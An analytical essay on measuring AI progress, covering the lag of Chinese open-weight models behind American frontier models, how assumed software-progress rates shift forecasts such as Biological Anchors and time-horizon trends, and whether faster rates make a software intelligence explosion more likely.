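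To convert a gap in score into months, researchers need to know how fast the leader has been improving. Mozilla estimates that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as those open-weight models can complete, and that the closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or 4.4 months. If the closed models' time horizon doubled only every 11 months, the same gap would mean a lag of nearly nine months.

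Leaders also improve in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of their releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was thus five months behind if compared with Gemini 3 Pro, or more than eight months behind if compared with GPT-5.

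### Public benchmarks and unreleased models

V4 Pro was about two months behind American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind according to CAISI. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. In mathematics, V4 Pro scored within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles that is also not public.

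The Decoder suspects that CAISI, as a government agency, has a political agenda. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones.

Dishonest reporting is probably not the explanation. SPAR (2026), a research project that compared 194 published scores with independent results, found that developers' own figures were about five percentage points too high, and that the excess did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

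The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how far impressions can diverge from tests of particular skills. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted its results with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested the model on 41 known flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. By September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to The Korea Times'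 *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves, which makes the true lag longer than the measured one. But followers also finish models before releasing them, so the measured lag is too short only by the leaders' delay minus the followers' delay. Nobody outside the companies knows that difference.

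### What keeps the followers close

The lag is surprisingly short given how much less compute the followers have. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) together, according to Epoch AI. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is quoted by 4o4-ai as finding it "surprising" that closed models' advantage did not grow from the second half of 2025 onwards. Lambert also thinks that closed models are more robust and useful than open-weight models with similar scores, so benchmarks may not capture all of their advantage.

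On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through aggressive and malicious distillation, according to The Korea Times. Anthropic has made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation, Tom's Hardware reports.

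Even if these companies distilled American models, it is a separate question how much that helped them. Distillation can be done on a modest scale. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that distillation could let a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, though Ho calls the evidence patchy and doubts that distillation makes up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Reasoning models, in particular, usually have to learn by trial and error on a large scale, and a follower must still pay for that.

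Kimi K3's poor hacking results are weak evidence for the accusations, though The Decoder saw them as support. A developer that copied a leader's answers might well do better on familiar tests than on long, unfamiliar tasks, but so might one that had less compute or trained its model with public benchmarks in mind.

Published research and hiring also help followers, but they help leaders as well. Large American companies read their rivals' papers and can copy open-weight models. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, and others have moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, so hiring may favour the leaders overall. Stealing a leader's weights would be faster than any of these, since the thief would not need to train a model. Lag measurements cannot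 show how much of a follower's progress comes from stolen secrets.

Access to chips probably matters more. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

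Slower releases would lengthen a developer's average lag even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. A developer that releases a model every six months falls another six months behind before the next release, which adds three months to its average lag. A year between releases adds six months. Moving from six months to a year between releases would lengthen Moonshot's average lag by about three months.

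Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because their developers face tighter protection against distillation as well as a shortage of chips. Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases already. Other developers may be less affected; DeepSeek, for example, is moving to Huawei chips. Access to chips doesn't fully explain the lag, since Amazon faces no export controls and its model Ergo was still about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

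### Why a steady lag does not reveal the diffusion rate

If a follower stays four months behind for a year, it has advanced as fast as the leader. That does not show how it did so. To see why, measure capability in months of the leader's progress, so that the leader advances by 1 each month and the capability gap equals the lag, L. Suppose, as in Gan's model, that the follower advances by r each month through its own research and by dL through diffusion, where d is the diffusion rate. The lag is steady when

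r + dL = 1, so d = (1 − r) / L.

If a follower is four months behind and makes 90% of its progress through its own research, its diffusion rate is 2.5% a month. If it makes only 20% of its progress that way, the rate is 20% a month. A follower that learned nothing from the leader but did research at the same speed would also stay exactly four months behind. Estimating the diffusion rate therefore requires a separate estimate of r. If the leader stopped, followers that rely mostly on their own research would respond very differently from those that rely mostly on the leader.

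Existing evidence fits both explanations. Ho guesses that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has, which would mean the followers kept pace mainly through their own work. But they did so with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute, which is easier to explain if they learned a lot from the leaders.

A better test would cut off one source of progress and see whether the lag grew. Something like this happened in late 2026, but it affected both sources almost at once. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and the rule on rented chips took effect in November. If Chinese developers now fall further behind, the average lag will not show which measure caused it. Comparing individual companies would be more informative, especially any that lost access to American models' outputs but kept their chips.

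## How far do forecast arrival dates move when the rate changes?

Forecasters mostly predict the arrival of an AI capability in one of two ways. Some estimate how much effective compute the capability will need and when a developer will have that much. Others extend the past growth of a capability measure, such as the time horizon. Changing the assumed rate of software progress can move the first kind of forecast by years but often doesn't move the second kind at all.

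### Forecasts that fix a compute requirement

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered the first method by estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted it would arrive in the late 2020s. Later forecasters also accounted for software by stating the requirement in effective compute.

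Suppose the capability needs N more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and software progress by a factor s, effective compute gains log₁₀ g + log₁₀ s orders of magnitude a year. The wait is therefore

T = N / (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ s) years.

When compute grows 4× a year, it supplies 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. Software progress of 3× a year adds another 0.48, so a capability four orders of magnitude away takes 4 / 1.08, or 3.7 years, to arrive. The last column of the table gives the wait for a capability three times as far off.

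| Software progress per year | Orders of magnitude from software per year | Wait for 4 orders of magnitude | Wait for 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.6 years | 19.9 years |
| 3× | 0.48 | 3.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 10× | 1.00 | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 20× | 1.30 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 60× | 1.78 | 1.7 years | 5.0 years |

Each increase in the rate saves less time than the one before. Going from 3× to 10× brings the nearer capability forward by 1.2 years, while going from 20× to 60×, a nearly equal proportional increase, brings it forward by only 0.4 years. Part of the reason is that the growth of effective compute depends on the logarithm of the rate, so doubling the rate from 10× to 20× adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. The other reason is that doubling the growth of effective compute halves the wait, but doubling it again removes only a quarter of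 the original wait.

The rate affects distant milestones much more than near ones. Raising it from 3× to 60× a year moves the arrival date of the nearer capability by two years and that of the further one by six. Errors in the estimated requirement also shift dates more when software progress is slow. Adding an order of magnitude to the requirement delays arrival by 11 months at 3× a year and 5 months at 60×.

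The formula treats both growth rates as constant, but software progress could speed up if AI does more of the research, or slow down as researchers run out of improvements. Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach forecast allows for a slowdown. Its compute requirement comes from a thought experiment in which an expert reads text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the expert needs. The researchers reason that a model whose output passes for human over the length of a scientific paper can probably do scientific work. An equation relating a model's prediction error to its size and training data then gives the compute needed. The result is a rough upper bound, because there may be ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than imitating human writing, so the researchers shifted their estimates downwards.

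The forecast started from a software gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5×), an estimate for image recognition, and adjusted it to apply to more general AI. It also capped the total gain, typically at about five orders of magnitude. The median date for AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution was 2029, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 2025 to 2084.

A ceiling on software progress can make the rate almost irrelevant. Suppose that software can supply at most two of the four orders of magnitude in the example. At 3× a year, the wait is still 3.7 years, because it ends before software reaches that limit. At 10×, 20× or 60×, software does reach it, and the wait is 3.3 years in all three cases because compute takes that long to supply the other two orders of magnitude.

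Epoch AI revised its 80% interval for the rate twice in 2023. Across the three versions, the lowest value was about 1.6× a year and the highest was about 6×. In the same example without a ceiling, the wait is 4.9 years at the lowest rate and 2.9 years at the highest.

### Why a compute catch-up rate gives the wrong date

The s in the formula has to be the rate of software progress at the frontier. No developer has reached the capability yet, so a follower's shortcuts, such as distillation, cannot help. If the frontier rate is 3× but a forecaster uses 60×, the top of MIRI's range for catch-up, the forecast in the example falls from 3.7 years to 1.7.

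The catch-up rate belongs in a second step, after the leader's date is known. A higher rate shortens the lag between the leader's success and a follower's but doesn't change the leader's date.

The two rates are harder to keep separate in practice, because forecasters usually have to rely on measurements of catch-up. The resulting rate is not always too fast, as the best-known forecast of this kind shows.

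### The miss in Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra estimated how much compute this would require in six ways. The lowest estimate, about 10^28 FLOP, started from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, covered all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra gave most weight to three estimates in between, for neural networks with roughly the processing power of a brain. Their medians ran from 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP, depending on how long a model must work at a task before its trainers can tell whether a change has helped.

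Cotra then projected when a developer could afford the training run. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and spending to double every two years after 2025, with a limit on each. She also expected software to become twice as efficient every two to three years. The projection gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030.

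Cotra's forecast now looks late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that central estimates from compute-based models and prediction markets fall in the 2030s, although a recent survey of AI researchers still gave 2047. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to software progress. He cites John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's later data, which found that Cotra assumed software progress of 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%, or 3×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6×.

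On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about three-quarters of that shortfall. Most of the rest arose because developers kept lengthening their training runs, which Cotra had not modelled. She was close on spending and the price of computation.

Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude. At the original rate of 3.6× a year, the date formula gives about 22 years to cover that distance. Correcting only the software rate shortens this to 13 years, which moves the date from about 2042 to 2033. Correcting everything shortens it to just under 12 years. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected the growth of compute to slow. Anson Ho of Epoch AI likewise thinks the original forecast may have been more than a decade too late because it underestimated software progress.

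Cotra's rate came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, or fell 1.7× a year. She lowered this to 1.3× because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, but not on a transformative model that did not exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in several skills. But this reduction explains less than a third of the gap between her figure and 3×, because her starting figure was already too low.

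That starting figure was an old compute catch-up rate. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task and researchers had already found the best improvements for it, while there was still plenty of room to improve at the frontier. Catch-up is probably faster than frontier progress for the same kind of model in the same years, but a catch-up rate from another field and decade can greatly underestimate frontier progress. The 3× rate that replaced it has a similar weakness, because it also comes from models reaching a given level of performance.

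Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on the rate of software progress than on any of her other three main inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that her model used single values for software progress and computation prices where it should have used ranges, which made its forecast too confident. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on the software rate.

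Such an analysis would also have picked out the compute requirement. Alexander argues that the choice among the biological estimates hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. That is true of the median, but the middle estimates alone differ by five orders of magnitude. At 3.6× a year, that difference moves the arrival date by nine years, compared with about ten for correcting the growth rate.

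It is also too early to say how large the error was, because Alexander compared the forecast with newer forecasts. If the true requirement is much higher than twelve orders of magnitude, Cotra's date could still be about right, because assuming too slow a rate would offset assuming too low a requirement.

### Forecasts that extend a trend in capability

In Cotra's model the requirement came from biology, so a faster software rate left it unchanged and brought the date forward. Other forecasters base their requirement on the record of AI progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, assumes that time horizons double every 170 days and does not use a software rate in the calculation. On that trend, models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, after eight or nine doublings.

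Adding one would make no difference as long as the trend continues. Suppose time horizons have been growing by h orders of magnitude a year. Over the same period, effective compute has been growing by log₁₀ g + log₁₀ s orders of magnitude a year, so each order of magnitude of effective compute has bought h / (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ s) orders of magnitude of time horizon. If the target is H orders of magnitude above today's time horizon, the requirement is

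N = H × (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ s) / h.

Dividing N by the yearly growth of effective compute, as in the date formula, gives

T = H / h.

When a target is dated by extending the current trend, the assumed rate of software progress doesn't change the forecast date, because a faster rate raises the orders of magnitude of effective compute required and the number gained each year by the same proportion. If a target is four years away on the current trend and compute grows 4× a year, a forecaster who believes that software improves 3× a year will conclude that the target needs 4.3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. One who believes in 20× will conclude that it needs 7.6, but both will forecast that it arrives in four years.

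The rate returns when one source of growth changes and the other does not. Redwood Research expects compute growth to start slowing near the end of its four-year extrapolation. To see the effect, suppose that compute growth drops at once from 4× a year to 2×, which means half as many doublings, and that software progress carries on as before. The wait becomes

T = 4 × (log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ s) / (log₁₀ 2 + log₁₀ s) years.

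At 3× software progress, slower compute growth moves the forecast arrival date from 4 years away to 5.5. At 20×, the date moves only to 4.8 years away, because compute had been supplying 32% of the growth in effective compute, compared with 56% at 3×. If compute stopped growing altogether, the waits would be 9.0 years at 3× and 5.9 years at 20×.

With a fixed requirement, the same two software rates gave 3.7 and 2.1 years, a difference of 1.6 years. With the trend and compute growth halved, the difference is 0.8 years. This difference grows as compute growth slows further, so the software rate matters most to a trend forecaster who expects compute growth to nearly stop.

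### When software progress also depends on compute

Software progress may slow when a developer stops getting more chips, because researchers test new ideas by training models and would have fewer chances to do so. Whitfill and colleagues include this effect in a forecast of time horizons.

1. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute: Y = F(AC), where C is training compute and A is the efficiency gained from software.
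2. Software improves at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments, E, and on the progress already made: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as software improves.
3. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. With compute growing as fast as it recently has, this adjustment takes only months.

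If developers keep dividing their compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, both E and C grow at the same rate as total research compute. The growth of effective compute is then 1 + λ/β times that rate. Time horizons and compute have both grown at roughly constant rates since 2019, which implies that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. The growth of time horizons is therefore proportional to the growth of compute:

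future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

If compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too, and the four-year target takes eight years, whatever the assumed rate of software progress. A forecaster who thinks software improved 3× a year while compute grew 4× has to set λ/β to about 0.8, and one who thinks it improved 20× has to set it to about 2.2. The ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth already reflects whichever value is used, so the software rate cancels again.

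Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then slows. The slowdown moves the forecast date for models completing month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer for harder targets because more of the wait falls after the slowdown. If compute growth halves two years from now, a target that was three years away on the old trend will take four, because only the last year of the wait doubles. A target that was six years away will take ten, because the last four years double.

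Some evidence supports the assumption that returns on effective compute are constant. In Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, a single slope relating log compute to log time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. But two families are not much evidence, and the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts. When the researchers let returns diminish to fit those results, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Slightly diminishing returns therefore move the date more than any plausible change in the software rate.

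Whitfill and colleagues make the more controversial assumption that compute is the only input to software research. In their model, adding human or AI researchers doesn't speed up software progress, so AI cannot accelerate its own improvement and a software intelligence explosion is impossible. They acknowledge this, and chose the assumption partly to keep the model simple. They say the forecast is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck or, if it isn't, until an explosion begins.

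They also tried adding human researchers to the model. With labour estimated at about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI and staff growing 1.6× a year, they found that halving compute growth would reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The four-year target would then take a little over seven years. Labour makes so little difference here because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. If AI systems counted as researchers, labour could grow far faster, and this result would no longer support leaving it out of the model.

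This weakness is most serious for the longest delays. Whitfill and colleagues forecast a delay of up to seven years for month-long tasks, but Redwood Research expects that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once models can complete tasks of that length. The forecast dates are more believable for shorter tasks, which models should be able to complete before AI does much of the research.

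Software progress might also depend only partly on compute. The next table shows how halving compute growth affects the four-year target under three assumptions. In the middle column, half of software progress slows in proportion to compute and the other half continues unchanged.

| Software progress before the slowdown | Software does not slow | Half of it slows with compute | All of it slows with compute |
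|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 5.5 years | 6.6 years | 8.0 years |
| 10× a year | 4.9 years | 6.1 years | 8.0 years |
| 20× a year | 4.8 years | 6.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 60× a year | 4.6 years | 5.8 years | 8.0 years |

Raising the software rate from 3× to 60× moves the forecast arrival date by at most a year, but changing the assumption about what drives software progress delays it by 2.5 to 3.4 years. For a forecaster who extends a trend and expects compute growth to slow, knowing how much software progress depends on compute would be more useful than a better estimate of the rate.

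Software progress could depend on compute not only for experiments but also for larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency at the largest scales and attributes most of it to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which improves efficiency more in larger training runs. Ho, at Epoch AI, puts the corresponding rate at 2.23× a year for models trained with 10^23 FLOP. Some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore be one old idea that yields larger gains as compute increases. If training runs stopped growing, that part of software progress would stop, however many experiments developers could still run.

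The evidence for this is mixed, and the experiments were small. Ho points out that AI capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. This counts against the idea that software progress comes mainly from larger training runs. It is weaker evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' model, because developers can give more compute to experiments even when their largest training runs hardly grow.

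## Does a faster rate make runaway software progress more likely?

In the standard economic model of AI research, a faster rate does make runaway progress more likely. If software improved faster than forecasters thought, the research behind it was more productive, so AI systems that take over that research are more likely to set off a software intelligence explosion. This holds only if research caused the improvement. If much of it came from imitating existing models or from ever larger training runs, a high measured rate is weak evidence of what AI systems doing the research could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

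### Why returns of 1 are the threshold

The returns to software R&D, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and doubling software efficiency lets twice as many of these systems run. Each doubling takes more effort than the last, because researchers find the easiest improvements first, but it also doubles the number of AI researchers.

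Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If the workforce also doubles each time, then at r = 2 the next doubling takes 1.4 times the effort and 0.7 times as long. At r = 0.5, it takes four times the effort and twice as long. At r = 1, the pace stays constant. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls acceleration "foom" and slowdown "fizzle", using Ajeya Cotra's terms. Some takeoff models replace r with research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments.

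### Estimating returns from a yearly rate

Researchers estimate r from the record of human research. They use much the same equation as Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, with total research effort in place of the compute used for experiments. Software efficiency then settles into growing λ/β times as fast as effort, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. That ratio is r, so

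r = λ/β = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of effort).

Returns are therefore above 1 whenever software has been improving faster than research effort has been growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts both rates at about 3× a year, which gives returns of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The effort figure reflects roughly threefold yearly growth in both staff and chips.

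Changing only the software figure from 3× to 10× a year multiplies any such estimate by 2.1. Changing it to 60×, the top of the published range for compute catch-up, multiplies it by 3.7. An estimate of 0.8 then becomes 1.7 or 3.0, and it would cross the threshold at about 4× a year. The growth of research effort matters just as much:

| Software progress per year | r if effort grows 2× a year | r if effort grows 3× | r if effort grows 5× | r if effort grows 10× |
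|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20× | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 60× | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

A forecaster therefore has to take both figures from the same period. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks software progress may have sped up since post-training became important. Research effort has probably sped up too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Combining a recent software rate with older figures for effort would make r too high.

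### The case for an explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the growth of software efficiency in several areas of computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster, so r was probably above 1. They also considered two obstacles: a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. Forethought, the research group that published the report, explains in its summary that better algorithms have already reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs. Both could therefore keep getting faster as software improves.

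Ho says that Eth and Davidson also pointed out that existing estimates of r relied on a conservative figure for software progress, 3× a year. Ho's best guess is 10×. Ho expects that correcting the figure would raise the estimates several-fold, but by the formula above it would only about double them.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates what would happen next. It starts when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. Davidson and Houlden started from a measured value of r for image recognition and adjusted it in steps:

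| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting value, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Because these adjustments are rough, the simulations draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that automation initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. As software nears that limit, r falls to zero.

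In 57% of the simulations, AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten years' worth. A year's worth is the progress made in a year at the recent pace, from software and compute together. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of that progress, so three years' worth equals six years' worth of software progress.

### What a faster rate does to the simulations

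Given the range Davidson and Houlden chose, r starts above 1 about 58% of the time. If every value were 2.1 times as high, that would rise to 92%. But their starting value comes from image recognition, so a new estimate for language models doesn't carry over directly.

One of their adjustments does use a rate of compute catch-up. To allow for hardware that stops growing, they multiplied r by 9/16, because Epoch AI found that image-recognition efficiency doubled every 9 months and OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. MIRI's median for language models is 16× a year, which means the compute needed halves every 3 months. Using that figure would multiply r by 3 instead of 9/16. The result wouldn't be a better estimate, because it would mix two fields and count distilled models, but it shows how much the adjustment depends on one old measurement.

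Crossing the threshold also changes the pace less than the word "explosion" suggests. In the median case, doubling the number of AI researchers working in parallel speeds up progress by only 23%, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency takes 5% longer than the last at r = 0.8 and 8% less time at r = 1.7. Leaving aside the ceiling, the first thousandfold improvement takes 12.8 times as long as the first doubling at r = 0.8, 7.1 times as long at r = 1.7, and 5.8 times as long at r = 3.0. Raising the software rate from 3× to 60× a year therefore shortens the time to a thousandfold improvement by a little more than half, while raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 shortens it 16-fold.

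A faster past rate also leaves fewer years' worth of progress before the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden treat 11 orders of magnitude as 11 years of progress, since effective compute has recently grown about 10-fold a year. If software alone improved 10-fold a year and compute grew about 3-fold, the same 11 orders of magnitude would be a little over seven years of progress.

### What a tenfold gain buys

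Efficiency matters in these models because it makes AI researchers more numerous, faster or more able. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that once AI matches top human experts, each tenfold gain in effective compute could bring three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and an improvement in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations, measured against people in the same profession. Greenblatt's median forecast is six such gains in the first year after full automation. Those gains would turn 20,000 AI researchers, each working at 50 times human speed and nearly as good as the best people, into 20 million working at 200 times human speed and about six standard deviations better than the best people.

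The estimate of how much ability improves with effective compute comes partly from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. If software was improving faster than Greenblatt assumed, the gap in effective compute between the two models was larger, and each tenfold increase improved ability less. A forecaster who raises the software rate should therefore lower the estimate of how much each tenfold increase improves ability.

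*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* provides the numbers to show how much this re-fitting matters. It asks whether today's AI already improves itself strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. That requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

1. The returns to software R&D, r, which it sets at 1.
2. The gain in capability from better software, which it puts at 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.
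3. The proportional increase in research effort that each extra point brings.

With those values, each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is equivalent to about 9% per point, and that figure is probably too high. So AI is not yet above the threshold, although the effect of each point seems to be growing.

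Raising the software rate to 10× and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to 7% and reverse that conclusion. But a faster software rate would also mean that each increase in effective compute brought fewer points. Re-fitting to account for this puts the threshold at 11% if training compute grows 4× a year. Even with a software rate of 60×, the threshold would be about 9%, roughly level with the current figure.

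After re-fitting, the strength of the feedback depends on software's share of the growth in effective compute, which rises from 44% at 3× to 62% at 10× and 75% at 60×, and cannot exceed 100%. Moving from 3× to 10× therefore strengthens the feedback by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.1.

### Gains from imitation and data

The fastest published rates measure compute catch-up, which includes savings from distillation that do not advance the frontier. Using 60× a year to estimate r would therefore count advances that AI researchers could not repeat at the frontier.

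Copies that need less compute would still help a developer run more AI researchers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the gains in the efficiency of running models. But Tadepalli estimated this kind of progress at only about 2.5× a year. If software improved AI research only by reducing the compute each copy needs, an estimate of r based on 3× would need to be slightly lower.

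Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports this with an experiment that compares the effect of moving from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a much newer open model, with the effect of moving from a 2019 collection of web pages to the carefully filtered text of 2025. Patel and Han still call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered much less.

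If people supply the better data, a larger workforce of AI researchers may not make it arrive any faster. Developers now spend billions of dollars on data, and an estimate of research effort that counts only staff and chips omits that spending. Including it would lower the estimate of r if data spending grew faster than the other inputs.

But AI might produce much of the data itself, for instance by building practice tasks for other models. That could keep software progress going without larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but probably not stop it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes better filtering of existing text,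 which probably brings a one-time gain, from new post-training data, which developers can keep producing.

### Gains that come from larger training runs

The most serious objection comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 3× trend. The researchers took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components made little difference. Newer ways of encoding word order, for example, made training 1.44 times as efficient. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains from four components multiplied to a 3.4-fold saving, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, they found a saving of only 1.3-fold. Even with estimates from other papers for better data and further design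 changes, the total was less than 100-fold.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute and was 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The researchers accounted for most of the missing gain by extrapolating this advantage to about 10^23 FLOP. A revised version of the paper puts the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from changes that save more compute in larger training runs.

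This matters for r because efficiency can appear to rise even when nobody invents anything. If developers keep using the same Transformer design in ever larger training runs, its advantage over an LSTM keeps growing. In one example from the paper, the efficiency of a series of such models improves by 63% a year measured against LSTMs, and not at all measured against ordinary Transformers. Under the usual formula, the whole 63% would be attributed to research. In a software intelligence explosion, training compute stays fixed, so this source of progress would stop.

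*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute, no matter how many AI researchers are working.

If only the remaining 12% of past progress could continue at fixed scale, Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.14. That figure is too low, because they had already lowered their estimate to account for fixed hardware. A new design that works especially well in large training runs would also bring a big gain to a developer that already has the chips. Ho and colleagues (2025) note that the gain available at a fixed budget may be much larger for a developer with more compute.

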